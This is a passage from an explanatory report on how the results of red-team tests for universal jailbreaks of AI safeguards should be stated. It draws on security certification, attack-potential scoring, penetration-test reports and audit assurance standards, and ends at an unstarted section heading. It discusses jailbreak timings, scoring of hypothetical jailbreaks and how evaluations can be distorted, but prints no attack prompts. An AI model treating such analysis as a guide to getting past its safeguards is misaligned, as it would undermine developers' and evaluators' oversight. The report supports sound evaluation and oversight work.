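An evaluator could put a fixed expiry date on every result, as is done with security certificates. Readers can check a date without knowing anything about the system. An expiry date also forces a new review even if nobody has noticed that attackers have improved. But any fixed period is partly arbitrary, and readers may take the date as a promise that the safeguard will hold until then. The period also has to be short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July, updates to it in August and GPT-6 models in September,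 so a result valid for a year would have outlasted several products.

The simulation by Clymer and colleagues gives a rough way to choose how long a result should remain valid. If risk takes three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, and the developer needs one month to respond, testers must find the jailbreak within about eight weeks. If the jailbreak appears just after one test ends and the next test takes two weeks, the gap between tests can be at most six weeks.

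Even six weeks is optimistic, because a test may miss the jailbreak. If each test has a 50% chance of finding it, the testers must run two within the eight weeks to reach 75%. Two tests of two weeks each leave gaps of only two weeks, so the team would spend half its time testing this one system. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, partly because it is hard to estimate how the risk changes between periodic tests. These periods come from an illustrative example, and for quicker harms such as hacking there may be no useful interval between tests.

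The alternative is to retest after specified events. This concentrates testing when a result is most likely to have stopped holding, and avoids retesting a system that hasn't changed. But somebody has to notice the event and report it. Usually only the developer knows when it has retrained a classifier, and a criminal who finds a jailbreak has every reason to keep quiet. The events also need a threshold. The developer in the safety case updates its models every 24 hours, so if every change voided the result, no result would last more than a day.

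The better rule is to retest after a listed event or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. The listed events cover known changes, and the fixed date limits how long an unknown change can go untested. A routine repair could trigger an automatic rerun of old jailbreaks, while a new model would need a full search by experts.

### What the wording should include

A statement of results should name the exact build and the dates of the test, along with the classifiers, access route, type of account and list of harms. It should then list the changes that void the result. For a null result, these would include:

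- a new or retrained model, even under the same name
- a classifier that the developer has removed, retrained or made less strict
- a new access route, or an exemption for a new group of users
- a public universal jailbreak for the system or its predecessor
- a new kind of attack that breaks comparable systems.

The statement should also specify when the system will be retested and who will watch for new attacks until then. For a fictional model, it might read: "From 3 to 14 August, we tested build 0801 of Model A through its public API, from ordinary accounts and with all classifiers on. We used 60 hacking requests and found no universal jailbreak. This result lapses on 25 September, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or loosens a classifier. Until then, the developer will search for new attacks and tell us within two days of finding one that works."

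A report should name who will keep watching the system, because the arrangements can be narrower than readers assume. OpenAI (2026) runs a permanent private bounty programme that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, twice the earlier reward. This gives skilled outsiders a reason to keep looking, but the programme covers only biology, so it would not pay for a hacking jailbreak like those AISI found. OpenAI also promised continuous automated testing of GPT-5.6 and further work with AISI. A government body can't promise a retest as easily, because it depends on the company for access. If it has no agreement to test again, it should say so and leave out the retest date.

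## How do security certificates state resistance to attack?

Makers of smart cards and passport chips must also describe the security of products that nobody can test against every future attacker. Many rely on a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Agencies from 12 countries, including the US, Britain and Germany, contributed to the 2022 edition. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

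The Common Criteria standard describes the result of an evaluation modestly, as "a level of confidence" in a product's security functions (Part 1, quoted in Persson, 2024, *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*).

### The security target

The applicant, usually the manufacturer, first writes a security target, which lists the security requirements it claims the product meets. The target can cover the whole product or only part of it. For example, a chip maker might claim that its chip keeps signing keys secret even from someone who steals the chip, but leave out the chip's wireless link. The laboratory then evaluates only the protection of the keys, so the certificate is no evidence about the wireless link.

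Applicants can write their own requirements or adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set for a category of product such as electronic passports. Two certificates based on the same profile are fairly easy to compare. When manufacturers write their own requirements, a buyer has to read both security targets to find out whether the certificates cover the same thing. AI developers are mostly like these manufacturers, since each has its own policy on what its safeguards must block.

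### What the assurance levels measure

Certificates commonly state an evaluation assurance level, or EAL, from 1 to 7. The level mainly records how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, though buyers can easily mistake it for a strength rating. The level names make this fairly clear. EAL1 is "functionally tested", EAL4 is "methodically designed, tested and reviewed" and EAL7 is "formally verified design and tested". According to Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022), assurance rises from one level to the next because evaluators examine more of the product, or examine it more deeply or rigorously.

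A laboratory can do an EAL1 evaluation cheaply and without the developer's help. At higher levels it also studies the design and how the developer builds and delivers the product. More scrutiny should catch more mistakes, but it doesn't make an unchanged product harder to attack.

Resistance to attack has its own scale within the Common Criteria, the vulnerability analysis levels AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Each EAL includes one of them.

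| Level | Included in | How evaluators look for weaknesses | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Search of public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Unstructured analysis | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | Analysis focused on areas of concern | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | Methodical, planned analysis | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | Methodical, planned analysis | High |

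EAL6 and EAL7 include the same vulnerability level, so an EAL7 certificate reflects a more rigorous examination but not resistance to a stronger attacker. The same is true of EAL2 and EAL3. A manufacturer can also add a higher vulnerability level to a lower EAL, which is one reason certificates often have a plus sign after the number.

### How evaluators score an attack

"Basic" and "High" refer to attack potential, a score for how much an attack requires of the attacker. The laboratory calculates the score by adding up points for five factors. *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria evaluation methodology also published as ISO/IEC 18045, sets out the factors as follows.

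| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 within a day, 1 within a week, 2 within a fortnight and 4 within a month; then 3 more for each extra month up to the fourth (13 in all) and 2 more for each one after that, with a maximum of 19 for anything over six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
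| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. "Restricted" knowledge is what a company shares under a confidentiality agreement, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. Specialised equipment includes sizeable custom attack programs or hundreds of linked computers.

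These factors can partly substitute for one another. An expert may do in a day what would take a less skilled attacker a month, and a good tool may remove the need for an expert. Evaluators look for the least demanding combination that works, because a sensible attacker would choose it.

The total determines which levels the product can still meet after a successful attack.

| Total | Attack potential required | Levels the product can still meet |
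|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

A product therefore resists Basic attackers only if no attack rated below 10 points can break it. A single successful attack below that threshold is enough to fail the product, however many others it withstood. A certified product may still have weaknesses that the laboratory knows about, provided that only an attacker stronger than the named class could exploit them. The methodology calls these "residual" vulnerabilities. For example, a product certified at AVA_VAN.3 can have a known attack rated at 15 points.

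### Scoring a jailbreak

Suppose an expert finds a universal jailbreak in six hours, using an ordinary laptop, an ordinary account and public information. Expertise scores 6 points and every other factor scores 0. The total of 6 is below 10, so the safeguards would fail even AVA_VAN.1.

Nobody has officially applied these tables to jailbreaks, but varying the example shows what would change the result.

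| Hypothetical jailbreak | Points | Highest level still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked jailbreak that a layman copies in minutes | 0 | None |
| Expert, six hours | 6 | None |
| Experts in several fields, six hours | 8 | None |
| Expert, six hours, needs restricted information | 6 + 3 = 9 | None |
| Expert, three weeks | 6 + 4 = 10 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Expert, six hours, uses up 50 accounts | 6 + 4 = 10 | AVA_VAN.2 |
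| Expert, six hours, needs sensitive information | 6 + 7 = 13 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Expert, more than six months | 6 + 19 = 25 | AVA_VAN.5 |

To earn any rating, the safeguards would have to take an expert with no special advantages more than two weeks to break. By this standard, the published results on commercial models are poor. AISI's best-known timings, 10 minutes for one system and over seven hours for a newer one, are both under a day, so they score 0. The newer system would still fail, although it would score higher than the older one because breaking it took an expert's new jailbreak rather than a public attack.

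The row with 50 accounts counts a banned account like a chip that an attacker destroys while trying to open it. The methodology was written with physical samples in mind, so applying it to accounts is a stretch, but a reasonable one. If the attack used up 100 accounts or more, it would score 10 points for access, and the safeguards could reach AVA_VAN.3. Bans could therefore add more points than several extra weeks of resistance would. A test can't measure this effect if the developer has exempted the test accounts from bans.

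Privileged testers, such as AISI's on GPT-5.6, raise a different difficulty. Their inside information should not automatically add 3 or 7 points to the score. If an outsider could find the same jailbreak without that information in another three days, the slower route scores lower, and the score is 6 + 1 = 7. Someone would have to repeat the attack without the privileges to find out whether an outsider could do this.

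The first row of the table matters most for the public, because a jailbreak's score there can drop from 6 points to 0 when its finder posts it, without any change to the product. Attack potential measures how hard an attack is, while Anthropic's draft severity scale also counts what a jailbreak lets people do.

### The limits of a certificate

The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, which has applied since February 2025, shows how certifiers keep such a rating from being read as a general promise. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets two certificate levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and 2 and "high" for AVA_VAN.3 to 5. If the manufacturer puts the scheme's label on a product, the label must also show the AVA_VAN level, so a buyer who knows the scale can see which class of attacker the evaluators had in mind.

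The manufacturer must promise to advertise the product as certified only within the certificate's scope, and to sell only products "strictly identical" to the evaluated one. Certificates identify versions precisely. The title of a certification report by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2015), identifies an Infineon chip as "M7892 B11" and gives the version number of each optional software library, including 1.02.013 for the RSA encryption library.

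A certificate is also limited by its assumptions about use. Evaluators judge an attack in the product's intended environment, and can dismiss it as infeasible if something in that environment prevents it. A server in a guarded room may earn its rating partly because of the guards. If someone puts the certified server in an unlocked cupboard, it lacks the protection that the evaluators assumed.

EUCC certificates last at most five years unless a national authority approves longer, but they can end early. When a manufacturer learns of a possible weakness, it must analyse the effect on the certificate, where applicable by calculating the attack potential. If the weakness isn't residual and the manufacturer can't fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate and the manufacturer must stop advertising it immediately. A December 2025 amendment (European Commission, 2025) requires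 a new evaluation after major changes to the product. In the recitals, the Commission also recognises that new threats can make it necessary to reassess a product that hasn't changed. The rule proposed earlier for safeguard tests similarly combines a fixed date with a list of events.

The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, is closer to a checklist. NIST validates a module against one of four levels of requirements, which don't correspond to scored classes of attacker. One record, reproduced by the software company Cryptsoft, covers a module built on the same Infineon chip and lists the hardware and firmware versions, the approved algorithms, an overall level of 3 and a validation date in September 2015. NIST normally keeps a validation on its active list for five years.

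Common Criteria certificates also usually include a statement that the certifier doesn't endorse the product and gives no warranty. The statement is useful to careful readers and protects the certifier, but it does little to help someone who sees only the word "certified" on a box.

### ROCA: a flaw that the evaluation may not have covered

In October 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw in how Infineon chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. To save time, Infineon's software used a shortcut called "Fast Prime", which gave the primes a recognisable structure. In an attack known as ROCA, anyone with the public half of a key could use this structure to work out the secret half without physical access to the chip.

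CRoCS, a security research centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, estimated in *Public disclosure* that breaking a vulnerable 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time, and a 1,024-bit key $40 to $80. The centre had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, in uses ranging from citizens' identity documents to software signing. Nemec and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

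Devices with the flaw had held FIPS 140-2 validations and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates since at least 2012. Infineon wrote in *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that the BSI had certified the key generation function, Fast Prime, as part of a software library, and that the certification processes had found no mathematical weakness in it.

In *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), the security company RSA argued that the certificate's claim was not false. It said that certification concerns whether a product implements a function securely, and that the evaluation never covered the security of Fast Prime itself. Under the 2022 methodology, evaluators similarly exclude attacks on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm from the vulnerability analysis, and check separately whether the product implements the algorithm correctly.

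This defence is technically plausible but not very reassuring to buyers. The flaw was in Infineon's own shortcut rather than in the RSA method, and the Czech researchers described it as a flaw in the implementation of key generation. A buyer of a certified chip that generates RSA keys would assume that the keys were hard to break, and could hardly have known that the evaluators might count the shortcut as an "algorithm" and not assess it. On the narrow reading, the certificate was probably true, but it was of little use for judging whether the keys were secure, which is what most buyers cared about.

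The exclusion greatly affects the score. Once the method was public, a proficient attacker (3 points) could rent 10,000 processor cores and break a 2,048-bit key in about five days (1 point). The total is 8 if the rented computers count as specialised equipment and 11 if they count as bespoke. Both totals are far below the 25 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

A buyer may not be able to tell from a certificate's title whether the certificate covers a flawed feature. The online database sec-certs lists a 2012 certificate for the M7892 B11 chip at EAL6+, with version 1.02.013 of the RSA library, the version named in the public vulnerability record for ROCA. The database lists the certificate as valid until September 2019, almost two years after ROCA was disclosed. The title of a later certificate for the same chip, BSI (2018), includes a newer library as an alternative to the old one, but doesn't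 show whether the flawed way of generating keys was still within scope.

In a November talk, Ansper (2017) summarized the lesson in a slide titled "Certified is not Secure". The subject mattered particularly to Estonia because the ROCA vulnerability affected its national identity cards.

An earlier case is less debatable. In 2013, Bernstein and colleagues reported breaking 184 RSA keys from Taiwanese citizens' smart cards, whose random number generators were faulty. Both the manufacturer and the authority had advertised the cards as having passed stringent certification. The researchers concluded that the generators fell far short of the certification standards, so these cards didn't do what the certificates covered. CRoCS attributes the fault to a manufacturing defect in some of the cards. Evaluating a sample can't rule out a bad batch later.

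### EUCLEAK: a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

In September 2024, Roche (2024) reported another flaw in Infineon chips in *EUCLEAK*, this time well within the scope of the vulnerability analysis. When chips running Infineon's cryptographic library calculated a common type of digital signature, the time taken by one step depended on secret numbers. By recording the chip's electromagnetic signals with a probe placed over it, Roche could recover the secret key and clone a YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to online accounts.

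An attacker would need to have the device for a few minutes, open its case, and then run up to a day of computation. The equipment cost about €10,000. According to Roche, the vulnerability had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or 5.

Those evaluations weren't careless by ordinary standards. The laboratories could examine the source code, which Roche didn't have, and the methodology lists this kind of attack. If the 80 evaluations had been independent, the rule of three would put each one's chance of finding the flaw below about 4%. But they probably weren't, because Infineon used related code in successive chips and laboratories working from the same guidance tend to look in the same places. A product with 80 null results may therefore have had far less scrutiny than 80 independent evaluations would provide.

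The certificates had named a strong attacker, so attack potential is a way to judge whether they were wrong. Roche was an expert (6 points) who used specialised equipment (4) and public information (0) and needed brief access to one device (1), which totals 11 before any points for time. AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to attacks that score below 25, so the claim holds only if finding and developing the attack took more than four months.

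Roche describes a project that ran for two years, with long pauses between short and often intense periods of work. The project earns 19 points for time if the rating counts calendar time, which brings the total to 30, beyond High, but the total might be below 25 if only working time counts. This is a rough guide, because an official rating would also use the separate tables for smart cards. But it shows that the certificates may have been correct when the BSI issued them.

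The certificates didn't stay correct, because Roche published the method in detail and an expert who follows it can skip most of the two years. If the attack now takes a week, it scores 12 and the chip can't meet anything above AVA_VAN.2. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some BSI-certified products had to be certified again because they met the criteria only with updated software. Most older devices can't receive such an update and will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

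Anyone who took "EAL6+" to mean "impossible to clone" read too much into it, because the certificates didn't rule out success by attackers above the High level. But after September 2024, even a reader who understood the certificate perfectly would have been misled if they hadn't heard the news. A product that fails its certificate can still be the best choice available. Roche advises people to keep using the affected login devices, which still protect them against phishing, a much more common threat than theft by someone with an oscilloscope.

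### Who chooses and pays the laboratory?

Critics of certification have long objected that the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory. A laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Even an honest laboratory has a commercial interest in finishing, and may decide in its client's favour when a score falls between two bands or an attack looks promising but would take another fortnight.

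The schemes respond by supervising laboratories and certification bodies. EUCC doesn't allow manufacturers to assess their own products, and a certification body must review the laboratory's results before it issues a certificate. Bodies that issue certificates at the "high" level must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. The assessors study the body's procedures, visit it, and assess the competence of laboratories it has relied on, in some cases by interviewing their evaluators. If the body doesn't correct the problems they find, the group of national authorities that oversees the scheme may publish a negative opinion.

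Peer assessment should deter obvious leniency, and it gives a bad laboratory something to lose. It is less suited to catching the small judgements described above, because a peer assessor sees only procedures and a selection of cases. The duty of peer assessment also doesn't extend to bodies that issue only "substantial" certificates. EUCLEAK doesn't prove the critics right, because an honest laboratory can overlook a subtle leak as easily as a compliant one.

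Government evaluators of AI are publicly funded and don't rely on developers' fees, which is an advantage. But AISI and CAISI depend on developers for access, and an evaluator that fears losing early access to the next model has a similar reason to be lenient. Neither body has anything like EUCC's peer assessment.

### What can AI evaluators borrow?

The most useful idea is to describe the attacker. "The safeguards did not resist an expert who had six hours, an ordinary account and public information" is much more informative than "the safeguards are vulnerable", and requires no new research. Evaluators could report all five factors whenever they find a jailbreak, including whether the attack depended on their privileged access.

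A favourable rating is much harder to justify. To say that a safeguard resists experts for a month, evaluators would have to infer from their own failure to break it that other experts would fail too. Common Criteria laboratories make that inference after studying the product's design, and EUCLEAK shows that it can still be wrong. AI evaluators have less evidence for it, because nobody can read a model's weights and see which requests it will refuse. For now, finding a jailbreak can establish a maximum rating, but failing to find one gives only weak support for a minimum.

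Certification also requires a stable specification, which AI safeguards lack. A security target for a chip can state that a key must stay secret, and people can agree on whether an attacker has obtained it. But whether an answer about pathogens is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, as the disagreements among Franco's five AI judges showed. The product also changes, and a company that retrains its classifiers every week would find it very hard to follow a rule that everything sold must be identical to what the laboratory tested. A protection profile for safeguards against hacking misuse could at least specify the test requests and the standard for a harmful answer, so that evaluations of different models tested the same claim.

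Evaluators would also need a shared catalogue of attacks. PSA Certified (2024), a scheme for chips in connected devices, gives its laboratories a fixed time for each evaluation and a document describing the attacks in scope. A government team with two weeks could offer something close to this. EUCC is stricter about the highest levels, AVA_VAN.4 and 5, which it normally permits only for product types with agreed evaluation methods, such as smart cards. AI safeguards have no equivalent. FAR.AI's 67 techniques are a start, but they include no adaptive attacks.

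The point values would need the most work. The methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for different technologies. Mature fields have made their own adjustments, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes separate guidance in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) and *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). The elapsed-time scale is clearly too coarse for jailbreaks, since it gives 0 points to almost every result AISI has published. Splitting the first day into smaller bands would help rank today's models, but it could also give weak safeguards a passing grade.

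The equipment score can also change over time. An automated attacker that counts as specialised equipment this year may be a free download next year, which would take 4 points off the same jailbreak's score. The basic score does not account for luck, which matters a good deal with jailbreaks. To calibrate a scale, evaluators would need many timed attacks by teams of known skill, and they have published only a handful. Until they have more, they would do better to report the five factors separately, without a total.

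## How do penetration testers and auditors word their conclusions?

Few computer systems get a security certificate. A hospital that wants to know whether criminals could get into its network is more likely to hire penetration testers, who attack the network with the hospital's permission for an agreed number of days and report what they found. Government safeguard tests are more like penetration tests than Common Criteria evaluations, because they also last days or weeks and end in findings instead of a grade.

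### Rules of engagement

A penetration test without permission would be a crime, so the client and the testers first put the permission in writing. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) includes a template for this agreement, called the rules of engagement. The agreement names the testers, the schedule, the systems they may attack and an "exclude list" of systems they must leave alone. It also covers the permitted techniques, both sides' assumptions, and what happens if the testers break something or run into a real intruder.

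The rules also set how much the testers know at the start. Testers imitating an outsider get little more than a range of network addresses, while those imitating a dishonest employee get an employee's account and information. If one team does both, Scarfone and colleagues advise starting with the outside attack, because the testers can't forget what they learn on the inside. The same applies to safeguard tests with privileged access, such as AISI's on GPT-5.6. A developer who also wants to know how long an ordinary customer would need to get past the safeguards should let the team attack as customers first, or bring in a second team.

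### What goes into the report

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to test government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure through its CHECK scheme. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes a penetration test as "a method for gaining assurance in the security of an IT system" by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools. The companies must write their reports to NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024). Most of the items it requires have an obvious equivalent in a safeguard test.

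| Item in a CHECK report | Equivalent in a safeguard test |
|---|---|
| Dates of testing | The same |
| Systems in and out of scope | Builds, access routes and kinds of harm |
| Any sampling | How the testers chose their requests from a longer list |
| Changes to the boundaries during the test | Updates to the model or classifiers partway through |
| Restrictions the customer imposed | Topics or techniques the developer ruled out |
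| Systems that each weakness affects | Builds and topics on which each jailbreak works |

The report opens with a summary for non-technical readers. For each weakness, the testers must confirm that it exists if they can, recommend a solution, and rate the risk as high, medium, low or informational. The rating combines the technical severity with the likely effect on the customer and any other protections in place. Testers may lower a rating because of those protections if they explain why, but on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, assessors may only raise the provisional level.

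If a customer insists on a test that won't yield much information, CHECK also requires the company to record in the report that it advised against the test and that the customer went ahead. NCSC's example is a test at the wrong stage of a project. Safeguard evaluators could use this rule when a developer offers them a prototype that it plans to change before launch.

A list of findings is seldom complete. Scarfone and colleagues note that in covert tests, which the client's technical staff don't know about, the team normally uses the simplest weaknesses that get it in and doesn't try to identify the rest. Similarly, a team that has found a universal jailbreak may have little reason to look for a second, so "the testers found one universal jailbreak" doesn't mean there is only one.

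After the client repairs the weaknesses, the testers may retest them. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a retest verifies the repair only if it repeats the original test exactly. A cheaper method is to have the responsible staff sign a document listing what they did, but then nobody has checked that the repair works. OpenAI's statement that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" AISI's jailbreaks is closer to the signed document than to a retest.

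### Why testers don't certify security

Winder writes in *Penetration testing* that a penetration tester "can never conclude that your network is secure". The tester can conclude only that they found no weaknesses at that time and with the knowledge they had. Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot. They are cautious about its conclusions partly because testers have limited time, and partly because testers either avoid techniques that might crash the client's systems or attack a copy that can differ from the real system in ways that hide a weakness.

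The client's staff can distort the result too. Scarfone and colleagues report that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before a test and loosen them again afterwards. Many organisations add unannounced tests for this reason. A model developer could distort a test in the same way without meaning to deceive anyone, for instance by sending evaluators a build with cautious classifiers and loosening the classifiers at launch. A government evaluator could run unannounced tests on a released model if the developer agreed in advance that some customer accounts would secretly belong to testers.

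A clean report is still useful despite these limits. CHECK testers must look for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope, and the standard lists the minimum steps for testing networks and web applications. The customer can therefore conclude from a clean report that a competent team tried the obvious attacks and none worked.

A test can also show how good the client's own security work is. *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, Ministry of Testing's reference page for software testers, compares a penetration test to a financial audit, in which outsiders check the work of a finance team that tracks the money every day. On this view, the most worrying finding is one the client's own staff should already have known about. Evaluators of safeguards could easily report how many of their jailbreaks the developer already knew about, such as two of three. Readers would then learn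 something about the developer's own red team that they couldn't learn from the total alone.

### The letter that customers see

A full report is useful to attackers as well as to the client, so companies rarely share it. Customers who ask for proof of testing often get a letter of a page or less.

Suppose a firm has six days to test an online shop. It leaves out the payment system at the shop's request and examines 20 of 300 servers. It finds two serious weaknesses and retests one of the repairs, while the shop's own staff sign off the other. The shop then tells its customers: "An independent firm tested our platform in May, and we have fixed all serious findings." Both statements may be true, but a customer will assume that the test covered credit card payments and that the firm confirmed both repairs. Two more sentences would have prevented this, so brevity doesn't justify the omission.

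An official logo makes such a letter more persuasive. CHECK reports must display the scheme's logo, but NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) explains that the centre assesses the testing companies, mainly for competence and method. It warns customers that a company's membership doesn't guarantee that using the company carries no security risk, because the background checks assess risk only at the time they are done. The logo therefore shows that the government has approved the testers, not that it has approved or even looked at the shop.

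A developer's account of a government test is in some ways a letter of this kind, because the developer decides which limitations to repeat.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors have more formal rules for how much to claim. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is a standard for checking information other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions figures. Practitioners who follow it give either a stronger or a weaker conclusion. The two differ in "engagement risk", the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion about information that is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to its users.

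For reasonable assurance, practitioners must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. They can then give a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the figures are correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, they may accept a higher risk, and they report only whether anything they saw suggests a material error. According to Ciferi, an online guide to the standard, the usual wording is that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the information is wrong.

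| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the subject | Enough to identify where errors are likely | Enough to identify and assess the risks of error |
| The client's internal controls | Consider the process that produced the information | Evaluate the design of relevant controls and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they are in place; sometimes test that they work |
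| Response to a warning sign | Do more work until it is clear whether the information is likely to be wrong | Revise the risk assessment and change the planned work |

Even limited assurance must be "meaningful", which means it is likely to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. A penetration tester with only an afternoon could still report what happened that afternoon, but an auditor who expected to learn almost nothing would have to refuse the job. Auditors must also pursue any warning sign until they can settle the matter, so they can't ignore it to protect a clean conclusion.

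At both levels of assurance, ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended readers. "The safeguards are secure" does not meet these requirements, because two competent evaluators could apply it to the same system and disagree. A list of harmful requests with a scoring rule is a better criterion, but if the developer chose the list, the evaluator would have to ask whether it was neutral and complete. If the list is too dangerous to publish, only people who have seen it can be the intended readers, and a press release would reach people outside that group.

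An auditor must also normally refuse work if the client restricts it so much that the auditor could not reach a conclusion. Where a law dictates the report's wording, the auditor must consider whether readers might misunderstand the report. If adding an explanation would not help, the auditor must refuse the work unless the law requires the auditor to accept it.

In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, an accountant carries out steps that the client has agreed to and reports the results without giving any assurance. Readers draw their own conclusions. Most published safeguard findings are closest to this kind of report, because they state a procedure and its result, as in "We tried 30 public jailbreaks, and this is how often the model complied."

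If accountants ever give assurance about safeguards, they will need red-teamers to attack those safeguards. ISAE 3000 already requires accountants to check an outside expert's competence and ask about interests and relationships that might affect the expert's objectivity. IAASB (2026) has amended its standards on the use of such experts, including ISAE 3000, for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Objectivity will matter here because experienced red-teamers have often worked for the developers they would be judging.

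### One test in two wordings

In a hypothetical evaluation, five government testers attack Model B from 5 to 16 October, working 400 hours in all. They use 80 hacking requests on eight topics and call a jailbreak universal if it gets usable answers to at least 60 of the requests. In the first week they find a narrow jailbreak that gets usable answers to nine requests, all on one topic. The developer retrains a classifier, and the testers receive the repaired build on the morning of 14 October. They spend that day retesting the jailbreak and the last two days searching for new ones.

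A penetration tester might write:

> "From 5 to 16 October, five testers attacked Model B through its public API, using 80 hacking requests. The developer exempted our accounts from bans and excluded image inputs. Finding 1, rated medium risk and since repaired, is a jailbreak that obtained usable answers to nine requests, all on a single topic, in build 1002. The developer retrained a classifier and supplied build 1014, on which the original jailbreak and 40 variants failed. We recommend that the developer rerun them after every update. We found no universal jailbreak in 280 hours on build 1002 or in 80 hours of new searching on build 1014."

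The last sentence matters most because customers will use build 1014, and the team spent only 80 hours looking for new ways to break that build. The earlier 280 hours count as evidence about it only if the repair did not make any attack easier. "Five testers spent 400 hours and found no universal jailbreak" would also be true, but it would omit this distinction.

To give limited assurance, the testers need a claim to check. Suppose the developer claims that an expert would need more than 40 hours, on average, to find a universal jailbreak. The conclusion could then read:

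> "The developer states that, on 16 October, an expert with an ordinary account would have needed more than 40 hours on average to find a universal hacking jailbreak in build 1014 through the public API, without using images. We did less work than a positive opinion would require. Based on that work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that this statement is materially wrong."

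The limited-assurance version leaves out the narrow jailbreak because the developer has fixed it and it never met the definition of universal. But it was still a warning sign, so the testers would have to find out before signing whether they could widen it. Government testers of Anthropic's classifiers did this with a program that improved a weaker jailbreak step by step. In the limited-assurance version, the testers also commit to the judgement that 80 hours were enough to be meaningful, which the penetration tester's version leaves to the reader.

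They arguably were. If the true average were exactly 40 hours, the developer's claim would be just barely false, yet a team like this one would still find nothing in 80 hours about 14% of the time, under the simple model used earlier for failed searches (e^−2 ≈ 0.14). ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either level of assurance, but a 14% risk is hard to call "acceptably low".

More testing by the same five people cannot support a positive opinion on the developer's claim. They could work the missing 104 hours in less than three days, which would bring the total on the repaired build to 184 hours and the risk down to 1%. But that calculation assumes that other experts are like these five and use similar methods, which extra hours from the same team can't confirm. A financial auditor who distrusts a sample of invoices can write to the bank or examine the controls that produced them. Nobody has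 a comparable second source for how long a stranger would take to break a model.

Auditors may well be able to give reasonable assurance on claims about what the developer did. An auditor could examine server logs and give an opinion on whether the classifier checked every API request between 14 and 16 October, or whether staff reviewed flagged accounts within a day. Such opinions wouldn't establish that the safeguards resist attack, but they would still be useful because even a good classifier gives no protection when it is switched off.

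Government evaluators can borrow either wording, but they can't claim to follow ISAE 3000 unless they meet all its relevant requirements, including rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as those for accountants. For now, the penetration tester's wording is the better one to follow because it doesn't require agreed criteria for what counts as a strong safeguard, and it keeps the jailbreak in the report.

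### Whom do the disclaimers protect?

Testers and auditors word their conclusions carefully partly to stay out of court. Scarfone and colleagues say that a test plan protects the test team because the client's management has agreed to the limits in advance. They also suggest that lawyers add clauses to limit liability, and that testers record their actions partly to answer accusations that they caused damage.

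But a limitation can protect its author and also inform the reader. When a CHECK company records that the customer insisted on an unsuitable test, it avoids blame later, and the reader learns not to rely much on the result. A limitation is informative if it would have been worded differently for a different test. "No test can find every weakness" is as true of a three-day test as of a three-month one, so it can't help a reader tell them apart. "The developer excluded image inputs" is specific to one test, and the reader learns from it where an attacker might succeed.

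The sceptic is therefore right about the standard paragraphs in every report, but wrong about the specific limitations that CHECK requires. The published findings on AI safeguards contain both kinds. CAISI warned that it hadn't tested altered copies of GLM-5.2, so readers knew exactly which attackers the result left out. OpenAI's remark that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks is reasonable, but it applies equally to the best and worst systems on the market.

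## What happened when the US government acted on a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5?

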